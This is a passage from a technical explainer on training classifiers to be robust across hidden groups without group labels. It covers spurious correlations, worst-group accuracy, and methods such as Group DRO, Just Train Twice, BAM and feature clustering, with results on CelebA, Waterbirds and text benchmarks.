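# Training classifiers to be robust across groups without group labels, and what noisy labels do to the methods

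## Why do accurate models fail on small groups?

A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. It learns from examples labeled with the correct class, and it can pick up any feature that predicts the class, including one that just happens to accompany it in the training data. Statisticians call such a link a spurious correlation. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes neural networks for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays that relied on metal tokens that differ between hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

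A model that relies on a spurious correlation can score well on average, because the correlation holds for most examples, and still fail badly on the few where it doesn't. Group robustness is the study of how to train classifiers that also work on those few. The best-known methods need an extra label on every training example, marking whether the correlation holds for it. That label is often expensive or missing, so much of the field now tries to do without it.

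### The blond men of CelebA

The usual example is CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits labelled, sometimes incorrectly, for many traits. The task is to predict whether the person has blond hair. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) breaks down the 162,770 training images by hair colour and gender. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports how well a conventionally trained model does on each group.

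| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test accuracy of the standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond women | 71,629 | 44.0% | 95.1% |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 | 41.1% | 99.3% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 14.1% | 89.1% |
| Blond men | 1,387 | 0.9% | 47.2% |

The class label *y* is what the model must predict, here blond or not blond. Gender is the spurious attribute *a*, which correlates with the class but does not determine it. A group *g* = (*y*, *a*) contains all examples with the same class label and attribute, so CelebA has four groups. About 24% of the women in the training set are blond but only 2% of the men, so a classifier could label every man non-blond and be correct for about 98% of them. A minority group is a group, usually small, in which the correlation fails, which in CelebA mainly means the blond men.

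Standard training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the *n* training examples:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{L_1(\theta)+L_2(\theta)+\dots+L_n(\theta)}{n}$$

Here *L<sub>i</sub>*(θ) is the loss on training example *i*, which is small when the model gives the right class a high probability. The attribute *a* plays no part in it. To see what ERM does to the groups, researchers report worst-group accuracy (WGA), the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. If *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the class that the model predicts for an input *x*, then

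$$\text{WGA}(\theta)=\min_{g}\;\Pr\big(f_\theta(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

The ERM model of Liu and colleagues has an average accuracy of 95.6%, but its accuracy on blond men, its worst group, is 47.2%, which is lower than random guessing would achieve. Blond men are so few that the average would be about 95.2% if the model misclassified all of them and about 96% if it classified them all correctly.

Part of the problem is that blond hair is the rarer class, at 15% of the images, and the model is somewhat less accurate on blond women too. But blond women and blond men have the same class label, so the 42-point accuracy gap between them is associated with gender.

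The 47.2% has become a standard baseline, but it makes the gains from later methods look larger than they should. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of training settings for ERM, chose the best by WGA on held-out data, and reached 79.7% on the same task. A new method that scores 80% is about 33 points above the standard baseline but only 0.3 points above their result.

### How averaging produces the failure

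The network usually does learn to classify the blond men in its training set, even though they carry little weight in the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained ERM models on CelebA until the loss stopped falling. On the worst group, these models classified 99.9% of the training images correctly but only 41.1% of the test images. They had fitted this group's training images without learning anything from them that carried over to new faces.

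Idrissi and colleagues reproduce the effect in a synthetic problem. Each input has a core feature that determines the class, a spurious feature that usually agrees with it, and 1,200 features of pure noise. The spurious feature has four times the scale of the core feature, so the classifier learns it much sooner. A classifier that used only the core feature would err about once in a hundred billion cases. ERM instead separates the majority examples by the spurious feature and uses the noise to memorise the minority examples one by one. New examples have different noise, so the memorisation doesn't help and the classifier relies on the spurious feature, which points to the wrong class for minority examples.

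Preventing memorisation does not help by itself. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network by ERM with a strong penalty on large parameters, which stops it from fitting every training example. Its accuracy on the blond men fell to 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing, while its average test accuracy was 95.8%. When a network cannot fit every example, minimising the average loss sacrifices accuracy on the group whose errors add least to that loss.

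### Four other benchmarks

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The class is waterbird or landbird, and the attribute is a water or land background. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Idrissi and colleagues report the same counts with both the bird types and the backgrounds swapped. The validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds, which makes tuning easier than with skewed data.

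The MultiNLI training set has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the model must decide whether the second sentence in each pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Because of how crowdworkers produced the data, 76% of the pairs with such a word are contradictions. The smallest of the six groups has 1,521 pairs, in which the second sentence follows from the first despite containing one of these words.

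In CivilComments, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the attributes record whether it mentions each of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection, set the usual scoring rule, which is to report the lowest accuracy across 16 groups: the toxic and the non-toxic comments that mention each identity. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, so many researchers use four coarser groups for training: toxic or non-toxic comments, with or without a mention of any identity.

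Colored MNIST, introduced in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), is an artificial dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) describes how it is made. Digits 0–4 are assigned to one class and 5–9 to the other, and a quarter of these labels are flipped at random. Each image is then coloured to match its final label, except in 20% of cases in one half of the training data and 10% in the other. Colour therefore gives the right answer for 85% of the training images, and shape for only 75%. In the test set, colour matches the label in only 10% of cases, so a model that relies on colour gets most of the images wrong. Class and colour together give four groups. Some versions use different colours and correlations, such as the one in *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024), which has blue and red digits with a 99% correlation.

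### Remedies that use group labels

If the average is the problem, the direct answer is to replace it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks, minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;R_g(\theta)$$

where *R<sub>g</sub>*(θ) is the average loss over the *n<sub>g</sub>* training examples in group *g*. Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and adjusts the weights gradually. At each step it takes an example, raises the weight of that example's group by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and updates the model in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with persistently high losses come to dominate the updates. The model does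 not see the group label at test time.

Minimising the worst group's loss fails on its own because large networks can memorise the training set. Once a network fits every training example, the loss is near zero in all groups, so the largest group loss provides almost no training signal. With ordinary settings, Group DRO and ERM both had a WGA of 41.1% on CelebA. With the strong parameter penalty, Group DRO reached 86.7%, against 37.8% for ERM. Stopping Group DRO after a single pass through the data gave 88.3%. Small groups are easier to overfit, so a further correction adds *C*/√*n<sub>g</sub>* to each group's loss, where *C* is a constant to tune and *n<sub>g</sub>* is the group's size. This raised WGA from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, but by only about a point on CelebA.

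Two simpler remedies balance the data. Group upweighting multiplies the loss of each example by *n*/*n<sub>g</sub>*. Drawing every group equally often during training has much the same effect. In CelebA, the loss weight is about 117 for an image of a blond man and 2.3 for an image of a non-blond woman. Group downsampling discards examples at random until every group is the size of the smallest. This leaves 5,548 of the 162,770 images in CelebA and 224 of the 4,795 in Waterbirds.

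The WGA figures below come from two studies that both used group labels on a validation set to choose the training settings.

| Study | Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | ERM | 47.8% | 63.7% | 66.4% |
| | Upweighting | 83.3% | 88.0% | 64.8% |
| | Group DRO | 88.9% | 91.4% | 77.7% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% |
| | Upweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% |
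| | Downsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% |
| | Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

On the two image datasets, downsampling, which discards most of the data, does about as well as Group DRO. It is also faster, at a median of 5 minutes per pass against 39, and less dependent on early stopping and strong penalties. When Idrissi and colleagues removed both, downsampling lost 1.5 points of WGA on average over four datasets (these three and CivilComments), while upweighting lost 12 and Group DRO 10.3. They explain this using linear models. If some boundary separates the classes perfectly, training without penalties ends at the boundary with the widest margin however the examples are weighted, so only removing examples can move it.

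The exception is MultiNLI, where negation words occur in just 7% of the pairs, so the spurious correlation is mild. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing there hurts the model more by reducing its data than it helps. Group DRO can weight a group only as heavily as that group's loss requires. It slightly lowers average accuracy, which was 92.9% on CelebA in tests by Sagawa and colleagues, against 94.9% for ERM. Liu and colleagues treat Group DRO as an upper limit on what a method without training group labels might achieve, and such methods try to approach its worst-group accuracy of 88.9% on CelebA.

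### Why group labels are often missing

The most obvious obstacle to labeling groups is expense. In CivilComments, annotators must mark every identity a comment mentions, as well as judge whether the comment is toxic. The original collection has about 2 million comments with toxicity labels, but only 22% of them also have identity labels, according to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022). *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) reports 448,000 comments with identity labels and 1,551,515 without.

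In other cases, the group information exists but can't be shared. *WILDS* notes that strict medical privacy laws often rule out sharing data, and that datasets from health care and criminal justice are hard to publish because disparities in those fields are politically sensitive. If a hospital releases scans without the patients' records, researchers don't have the attributes that would define the groups.

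The hardest case is an attribute that nobody thought of. No annotator would have recorded the metal tokens in the X-rays before somebody noticed that networks were using them. A rough guess at the attribute can still help a lot. Sagawa and colleagues trained Group DRO on CelebA with labels for wearing lipstick and four irrelevant traits, such as eyeglasses, instead of gender labels. Combined with hair colour, these form 64 groups, and the method still reached a WGA of 78.9% on the original four groups. But wearing lipstick correlates closely with gender, and somebody had to suspect gender to choose it. Several spurious attributes make the problem harder, because a model that stops relying on a known one may rely more heavily on another, as Chakraborty and colleagues point out.

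### Three levels of access

"Without group labels" can describe different situations, and results are comparable only within the same one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish three such situations in *Change is Hard*, a benchmark of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets.

With full access, every training example has a group label and so does every validation example. Group DRO, upweighting and downsampling need this.

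With validation-only access, the training examples have no group labels, but a smaller held-out set does. In CelebA, that set has 19,867 images. Researchers most often use the held-out set for tuning. They train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best worst-group accuracy on that set. Just Train Twice infers likely minority examples from a first model's mistakes, but it relies on the held-out group labels for tuning. Other methods refit part of the network on the held-out examples, so the group labels directly affect the model's weights.

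When neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels, methods designed to balance groups can balance only classes, and tuning must rely on a substitute for worst-group accuracy (WGA), such as worst-class accuracy.

Even ERM, which ignores groups in training, can fall at different levels depending on whether model selection uses group labels. Idrissi and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to reach 79.7% on CelebA. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's WGA fell by an average of 15.6 points across their four datasets. Yang and colleagues tuned ERM by worst-class accuracy, with no group labels in the training or validation set, and measured 57.6% on CelebA. Their setup differed in other ways too, so the labels may not account for all of the difference. At every level, the test set must have group labels because WGA can't be computed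 without them.

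## How can a model's mistakes replace group labels?

When training examples have no group labels, a model's mistakes can serve as a rough proxy for which examples belong to the minority. Suppose a network has trained only briefly on CelebA and has learned that men are rarely blond. It will classify nearly all the non-blond men correctly and most of the blond men incorrectly, so its errors will include far more blond men than a random sample of the same size. A second round of training can then give the misclassified examples more weight.

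A model's mistakes can replace group labels only if the network learns the spurious feature before the feature that determines the class, and is kept from memorising the examples where the spurious feature suggests the wrong class. An ERM model that has fitted 99.9% of the blond men in its training set makes almost no mistakes on them, so its mistakes are of little use for identifying that group.

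### Which feature does a network learn first?

Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, compared easy and hard spurious attributes by swapping the attribute with the class. Their version of Colored MNIST has ten digits and ten colours, and the colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to recognise the digit got only 50.3% right on test images in which digit and colour were unrelated, against 96.4% for a network whose training data had no such correlation. But a network trained to recognise the colour got 99.97% right, even though the correlation was just as strong. The same pattern appeared in images of objects with artificial corruptions, where the correlation lowered accuracy at recognising the object but hardly affected accuracy at recognising the type of corruption. Nam and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation hurts only when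 the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the class.

The training losses fit this account. When colour was the spurious attribute, the loss on images with the usual colour fell quickly to zero. The loss on the exceptions first rose, and began to fall only when the other loss was near zero. When digit and colour swapped roles, the two curves were almost indistinguishable. For Waterbirds, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports a similar order, with the part of the network's output that came from the background settling much earlier in training than the part that came from the bird.

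One explanation is that the easy feature uses up the training signal. Let *m* be an example's margin, which is positive if the model classifies the example correctly and grows with the model's confidence. For two classes, the usual loss and the strength of its gradient are

$$L=\log\left(1+e^{-m}\right),\qquad \left|\frac{dL}{dm}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The gradient has strength 0.5 at a margin of 0 and about 0.007 at a margin of 5. Once colour alone gives most images a large margin, those images contribute almost nothing to further learning, including learning about shape. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for a simplified network with two interacting features, where strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

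Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, worked out how fast each feature gains influence at the very start of training. In their model, every input is the sum of a core feature *v<sub>c</sub>*, a spurious feature *v<sub>s</sub>* and noise. Up to a common factor that grows with training time, the two features contribute to the output for class *c* in proportion to

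$$\text{core: }\;\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{spurious: }\;\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s}-n_{c',s}}{n}$$

where *n<sub>c</sub>* is the number of examples in class *c*, *n<sub>c,s</sub>* is the number of those that have the spurious feature, and *n<sub>c′,s</sub>* is the number in the other class that have it. A spurious feature that is large and occurs almost entirely in one class therefore dominates early on. It pushes the output for majority examples towards the right class and the output for minority examples towards the wrong one, so the two become separable within the first few passes through the data (epochs).

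These results use approximations that treat the network as nearly linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) avoids them and follows a two-layer network through a full training run. Each example has *d* inputs that are either +1 or −1, and the class depends on whether the first two differ. Neither of these inputs predicts the class alone, but a third, spurious input does for all but a small fraction λ of the examples. The network's weights on both features grow by a similar percentage at each step, but the spurious feature gets a head start roughly √*d* times larger. It soon determines the predictions, and the large margins on majority examples then suppress the learning of the true rule. As *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, even with about as much data as the network would need to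 learn the true rule without the spurious feature.

The proof requires λ to shrink towards zero as *d* grows. In simulations with a larger minority, the network eventually learned the true rule without forgetting the spurious one. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that Just Train Twice assumes spurious features are learned faster, and that this assumption had lacked a theoretical justification. Their proof justifies the assumption only for an extreme correlation in a very simple network.

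Networks don't always learn the spurious feature before the core one. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial datasets in which they could set the difficulty of both features. When the spurious feature was much simpler than the core one, the network learned it in a distinct first phase, and Just Train Twice picked out minority examples. In a harder dataset, both features had a hierarchical structure in which learning the simple parts helps with the complex ones, and the network learned the two features side by side. The overlap between the examples the method flagged and the true minority (intersection divided by union) then stayed below 0.5, and giving the flagged examples more weight didn't improve worst-group accuracy. Qiu and colleagues argue that the popular benchmarks all have unusually simple spurious features, which would make methods based on early mistakes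 look more general than they are.

### CVaR DRO: weighting the highest losses

The most direct way to use the proxy is to train on whichever examples currently have the highest loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance, is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. CVaR DRO minimises it:

$$J_{\text{CVaR}}(\theta,\alpha)=\max_{q}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\,L_i(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\quad 0\le q_i\le\frac{1}{\alpha n},\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i=1$$

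The *q<sub>i</sub>* are weights on the training examples. No weight can exceed 1/(α*n*), so the maximum gives that weight to the α*n* examples with the highest loss and zero to the rest. If α is no larger than the smallest group's share of the data, the average loss on these examples is at least as high as the average loss of any group. Lowering it therefore limits the loss on every group, including groups nobody has defined.

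The guarantee holds but is loose, because the examples with the highest losses need not come from the worst group. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, the best α for CelebA was 0.00852, which is the share of blond men. The method could have put all its weight on the 1,387 blond men, but it included only 13% of them. On Waterbirds, with α at 0.2, the smallest group made up between 1% and 10% of the weighted examples, and this share fluctuated during training. As the model improves on the weighted examples, their losses fall and other examples replace them.

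### Learning from Failure: a biased model beside a debiased one

Nam and colleagues instead train two networks at the same time. The first is meant to be as biased as possible, and the second gives more weight to the examples that the first has difficulty classifying.

The biased network uses a loss called generalised cross-entropy. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, this loss and its gradient are

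$$\text{GCE}(p)=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\text{GCE}=p^{\,q}\;\nabla_\theta\,\text{CE}$$

where CE is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the weights in CVaR). The factor *p<sup>q</sup>* shrinks the gradient of examples that the network finds hard. With *q* = 0.5, an example with a probability of 0.81 keeps 90% of its usual gradient, and one with a probability of 0.04 keeps only 20%. The network therefore reinforces whatever it learned first.

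At every step, the debiased network trains on the same batch with ordinary cross-entropy, but multiplies the loss of each example by

$$W=\frac{\text{CE}_B}{\text{CE}_B+\text{CE}_D}$$

where CE<sub>B</sub> and CE<sub>D</sub> are the two networks' losses on that example. If the biased network has a loss of 3 and the debiased one a loss of 1, the weight is 0.75. If the biased network's loss is only 0.1, the weight drops to 0.09.

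The method works only if the first network is deliberately biased. On Colored MNIST with a 99% correlation between digit and colour, it reached 74.0% accuracy on test images where the two were unrelated. When Nam and colleagues trained the first network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy fell to 49.9%, no better than the 50.3% of a standard model. An ordinary network learns some of the true rule along with the spurious one, which blurs the difference between the examples it finds easy and hard.

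On CelebA, accuracy averaged equally over the four groups rose from 70.3% to 84.2%, close to Group DRO's 85.4%. This average does not show worst-group accuracy, which Liu and colleagues later measured at 77.2% using a larger network.

### Just Train Twice: one list of mistakes

Liu and colleagues simplified the procedure. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs no special loss and no second network running in parallel:

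1. Train an identification model by ERM for *T* epochs.
2. Collect the error set *E*, which consists of all training examples that this model misclassifies.
3. Train a final model from the original starting point, counting each example in *E* λ<sub>up</sub> times.

The final model minimises

$$J_{\text{JTT}}(\theta)=\lambda_{\text{up}}\sum_{i\in E}L_i(\theta)+\sum_{i\notin E}L_i(\theta)$$

Stopping early keeps the identification model from memorising the exceptions. The best settings were one epoch and an upweighting factor of 50 for CelebA, 60 epochs and a factor of 100 for the much smaller Waterbirds, and two epochs and a factor of 6 for both MultiNLI and CivilComments. Liu and colleagues chose all these settings using validation group labels.

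They compared five methods on four datasets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 47.2% (95.6%) | 72.6% (97.3%) | 57.4% (92.6%) | 67.9% (82.4%) |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% (82.5%) | 75.9% (96.0%) | 60.5% (92.5%) | 68.0% (82.0%) |
| Learning from Failure | 77.2% (85.1%) | 78.0% (91.2%) | 58.8% (92.5%) | 70.2% (80.8%) |
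| JTT | 81.1% (88.0%) | 86.7% (93.3%) | 69.3% (91.1%) | 72.6% (78.6%) |
| Group DRO, with training group labels | 88.9% (92.9%) | 91.4% (93.5%) | 69.9% (88.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO on average, ranging from about half on MultiNLI to nearly all on CivilComments. But it lowered average accuracy, by 7.6 points on CelebA.

The table made JTT the standard point of comparison for later methods, but it dates from 2021 and uses the weak ERM baseline. On CelebA, JTT scores only 1.4 points higher than the better-tuned ERM model of Idrissi and colleagues. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the classes alone does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

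### What is in the error set?

As a substitute for group labels, the error set of CelebA captures 94.7% of the blond men, but they make up only 9.4% of it. This table shows what the rest consists of, using the group sizes and a measure that Liu and colleagues call enrichment. Enrichment is how many times more common a group is in the error set than in the training set. The last column is calculated from the other two and is not a figure that they report.

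| Group | Share of training set | Enrichment | Share of error set (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 0.9% | 10.44 | 9% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 5.42 | 76% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 0.32 | 13% |
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 0.01 | 0.4% |

About three quarters of the error set are blond women, for whom the correlation with gender is supposed to hold. The reason is probably that blond hair is rare. Even among the women, about 76% are not blond, so a model that has trained for one epoch leans towards "non-blond" for everyone. (The last two enrichment figures may be in the wrong order, since a model that relies on gender should make more mistakes on non-blond women than on non-blond men. The share of blond women would be the same either way.)

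The error set has about 14,000 images, and JTT counts each one 50 times. By a calculation from the same figures, this upweighting raises the share of blond people in the weighted data from 15% to about 72%, but the share of men among the blond people only from about 6% to 11%. Much of JTT's effect on the CelebA data is therefore to rebalance the classes, well past an even balance.

Experiments suggest that upweighting these blond women helps. When Liu and colleagues removed the examples that follow the correlation, mostly blond women, from CelebA's error set, worst-group accuracy dropped considerably. They didn't retune the upweighting factor afterwards, which may account for some of the drop. In another test, they used the true group labels to upweight only the groups that contradict the correlation, blond men and non-blond women. Worst-group accuracy was 57.2%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.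 Non-blond women are the largest group in CelebA, so giving them more weight makes the shortage of blond examples worse.

Class balance can't be the whole explanation, though. In a comparison by Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, balancing the two classes gave 46.1% on CelebA, slightly less than ERM's 47.7%. JTT's further shift towards blond hair, its extra weight on blond men or its training settings must also contribute. Nobody seems to have separated these effects on CelebA.

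Liu and colleagues altered the Waterbirds error set in several ways. By the same calculation as for CelebA, the set has about 257 images, and about 53% of them are waterbirds on water, another group that follows the correlation but belongs to the rarer class. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Swapping every image in the original error set for a random one from the same group barely changed the accuracy, which was 86.0%. So the Waterbirds error set helps the final model through its mix of groups, and the individual mistakes carry little information beyond that. A method that produced the same mix without looking at any mistakes should do about as well.

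Liu and colleagues also found that the error set works better if it stays fixed than if it is updated during the second round of training with the final model's current mistakes.

| Error set on Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed, as in standard JTT | 86.7% |
| Updated every 50 epochs | 88.6% |
| Updated every 30 epochs | 86.8% |
| Updated every 20 epochs | 72.1% |
| Updated every 10 epochs | 77.1% |

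Occasional updates did not lower performance, but frequent ones lowered it by 10 to 15 points. This may explain some of the difference between JTT and CVaR DRO, which changes its selection at every step.

The error set is an even cruder proxy for group labels on text. In MultiNLI, it contains 67.1% of the worst group's examples, but they make up only 2.2% of the error set. In CivilComments, toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, and non-toxic comments are less than a tenth as common. The identification model has evidently learned to call most comments non-toxic, so its mistakes help pick out toxic comments, the rare class, but barely distinguish between identities.

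An example can also be hard for reasons unrelated to groups. The bird may be small or partly hidden, or the class label may be wrong. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* warns that the usual difficulty scores mix up how hard the core feature is to recognise with whether the spurious feature misleads the model, and recommends measuring the two separately.

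### BAM: making the first model more biased

JTT depends on stopping the identification model at the right time. On Waterbirds, JTT's worst-group accuracy was high when the identification model trained for 40 to 60 epochs and fell when it trained for much less or much more. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (Li, Liu and Hu, 2023) introduces BAM, a method that aims to make the timing less important. BAM gives every training example its own adjustable correction, so that the network memorises the hard ones less.

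Let *z*<sub>θ</sub>(*x<sub>i</sub>*) be the network's scores for example *i*, one per class. The first stage minimises

$$R_1(\theta,b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(z_\theta(x_i)+\lambda b_i,\;y_i\big)$$

where ℓ is the loss and *b<sub>i</sub>* is a list of corrections to the scores, also one per class. The corrections start at zero and the algorithm learns them together with the network. The setting λ controls their strength, and λ = 0 gives ordinary ERM.

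For an easy example, the network soon produces the right scores, so the correction *b<sub>i</sub>* stays small. For a hard one, the loss stays high, and each step moves *b<sub>i</sub>* further towards the correct class until the correction fits the label by itself. The loss then falls, and the network gets little gradient from that example. Li and colleagues saw this on Waterbirds, where the learned corrections were generally larger for minority examples than for majority examples.

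After the first stage, BAM discards the corrections and collects the examples the network misclassifies into an error set. It then upweights this set as JTT does, but continues training the same network instead of starting a new one. On Waterbirds, continuing gave better worst-group accuracy than starting again, for every first-stage length Li and colleagues tried.

The corrections make it less critical how long the first stage runs. Without them, lengthening it from 80 to 120 epochs reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 82.2% to 68.9%. With them, at λ = 70, accuracy stayed between 88.5% and 88.8%. The corrections add a setting to choose, λ, although values from 0.5 to 100 all gave between 88.6% and 90.2% when Li and colleagues tuned the other settings.

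BAM improves modestly on JTT. Li and colleagues ran both methods three times and used validation group labels to choose the settings. BAM scored 89.2% on Waterbirds against JTT's 86.8%, 83.5% on CelebA against 78.7%, and 71.2% on MultiNLI against 68.1%. Their JTT result on CelebA is 2.4 points below the original one, which suggests how much these numbers vary between studies.

### Signals that remain after training

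All these methods use differences that fade as the network fits its training data. The network still treats minority examples differently after that, because it tends to memorise them one by one. In *FairDropout*, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025) looked for signs of this memorisation in a network trained on CelebA. They took 100 minority images and 100 others, and for each image switched off the most important neurons one at a time until the prediction changed. The predictions for minority images generally changed after fewer neurons were switched off. In about 75% of cases, switching off the neurons tied to a minority image also improved worst-group accuracy on the test set, which suggests that memorising these images makes the network somewhat worse at classifying new ones.

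Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, turned this fragility into a much cheaper test in August 2026. It blurs each training image and checks whether a fully trained model *f* changes its prediction:

$$s_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } f(\text{blur}(x_i))\neq f(x_i)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The blur removes fine detail over about a tenth of the image's width but keeps the overall shapes and colours. A prediction based on a water background should therefore stay the same, while one based on memorised details will often change. The test needs only two predictions per image, with no early stopping or threshold. Combining *s<sub>i</sub>* with the class label gives four pseudo-groups, and a new model then trains on equal numbers of images from each.

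On Waterbirds, the blur test flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, but only 7.3% and 3.5% of the two majority groups. Its recall, the share of all minority images that it flagged, was 70.4%. Its precision, the share of flagged images that were minority images, was only 36.6% because the majority groups are so much larger. The enrichment figures for JTT's Waterbirds error set imply a recall of about 49% and a precision of about 46% for the same two minority groups. The blur test thus found more of the minority images but also raised more false alarms, although the two studies trained their networks differently.

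Retraining with these pseudo-groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups. Kumar used no group labels at any stage, a stricter setting than JTT's. But 57.3% is a low starting point, since Idrissi and colleagues got 85.5% on Waterbirds from ERM alone, tuned with validation group labels. Kumar's evidence also comes from only one dataset, one random seed and one blur width. Waterbirds may be especially favourable because a forest or a lake is still recognisable when blurred. If the spurious attribute were a fine detail, such as the metal tokens in the chest X-rays, blurring could erase it and change the predictions for the majority instead.

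## Can hidden groups be recovered by clustering or by comparing models?

JTT's error set divides the training data into two parts, the misclassified examples and the rest. Group DRO and the balancing methods need every example to be assigned to one group. Several methods first infer these assignments, then train on them as if annotators had supplied them. Some infer the groups from the features of a trained network, where examples from the same group may lie close together. Others use disagreements between models or between datasets.

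### Clustering a network's features

A network that has only learned to recognise blond hair may still arrange its internal features partly by gender. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, built a method called GEORGE on this observation:

1. Train a model by ERM and take the features that feed its final layer.
2. Compress these features to fewer dimensions and cluster them separately within each class.
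3. Train a new model with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

The argument for clustering the model's features is that its predictions depend only on them. If two groups in the same class had identically distributed features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A large accuracy gap therefore means that the groups lie in at least partly different regions of feature space, although a clustering algorithm may still draw the boundary in the wrong place.

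Small groups are the hardest to find. Standard clustering algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. GEORGE therefore splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and keeps the extra ones only if they are distinct enough.

Sohoni and colleagues compared the clusters with the true groups. For the cluster that best matches each group, the table shows precision and recall values that every run met or exceeded.

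| Group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Blond men, using BiT features | 6% | 0.93 | 0.68 |

With ERM features, the best CelebA cluster contained most of the blond men, but they could make up as little as one-seventh of it. Group DRO on these clusters raised WGA from 40.3% to only 53.7%, compared with 89.3% using the true groups. Sohoni and colleagues then clustered features from BiT, an image model pretrained on a very large general dataset. The blond men's cluster became much purer and WGA rose to 87.3%, so poor clustering had been the main obstacle on CelebA. On the other datasets, BiT features did worse than ERM features, and GEORGE has no rule for choosing which features to use.

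GEORGE uses no group labels for training or tuning. It keeps the version of the model whose accuracy on its worst validation cluster is highest. On Waterbirds, this gave a WGA of 76.2% when the validation set was weighted to match the training set's group proportions. Without the weighting, minority groups make up a larger share of the validation set than of the training set, and WGA was 83.3%, close to the 83.8% from selecting with the true groups.

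Clustering can also reveal groups that nobody defined. In a collection of skin-lesion images, about half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch next to them, which makes them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE found a cluster of benign images without patches in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in every other cluster. Finding these harder cases did not improve the model's performance on them, as its score for ranking malignant above benign lesions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.876, against 0.875 for ERM.

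### Clustering explanations

A network's features also contain information that the network doesn't use in its predictions. ExMap (Chakraborty et al.) therefore clusters heatmaps that show how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. It computes each heatmap by working backwards from the network's output, layer by layer, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. ExMap clusters the heatmaps of all validation images together, then combines each image's cluster with its class label to form pseudo-groups. These can replace the group labels in JTT or in last-layer retraining, which refits only the final classifier.

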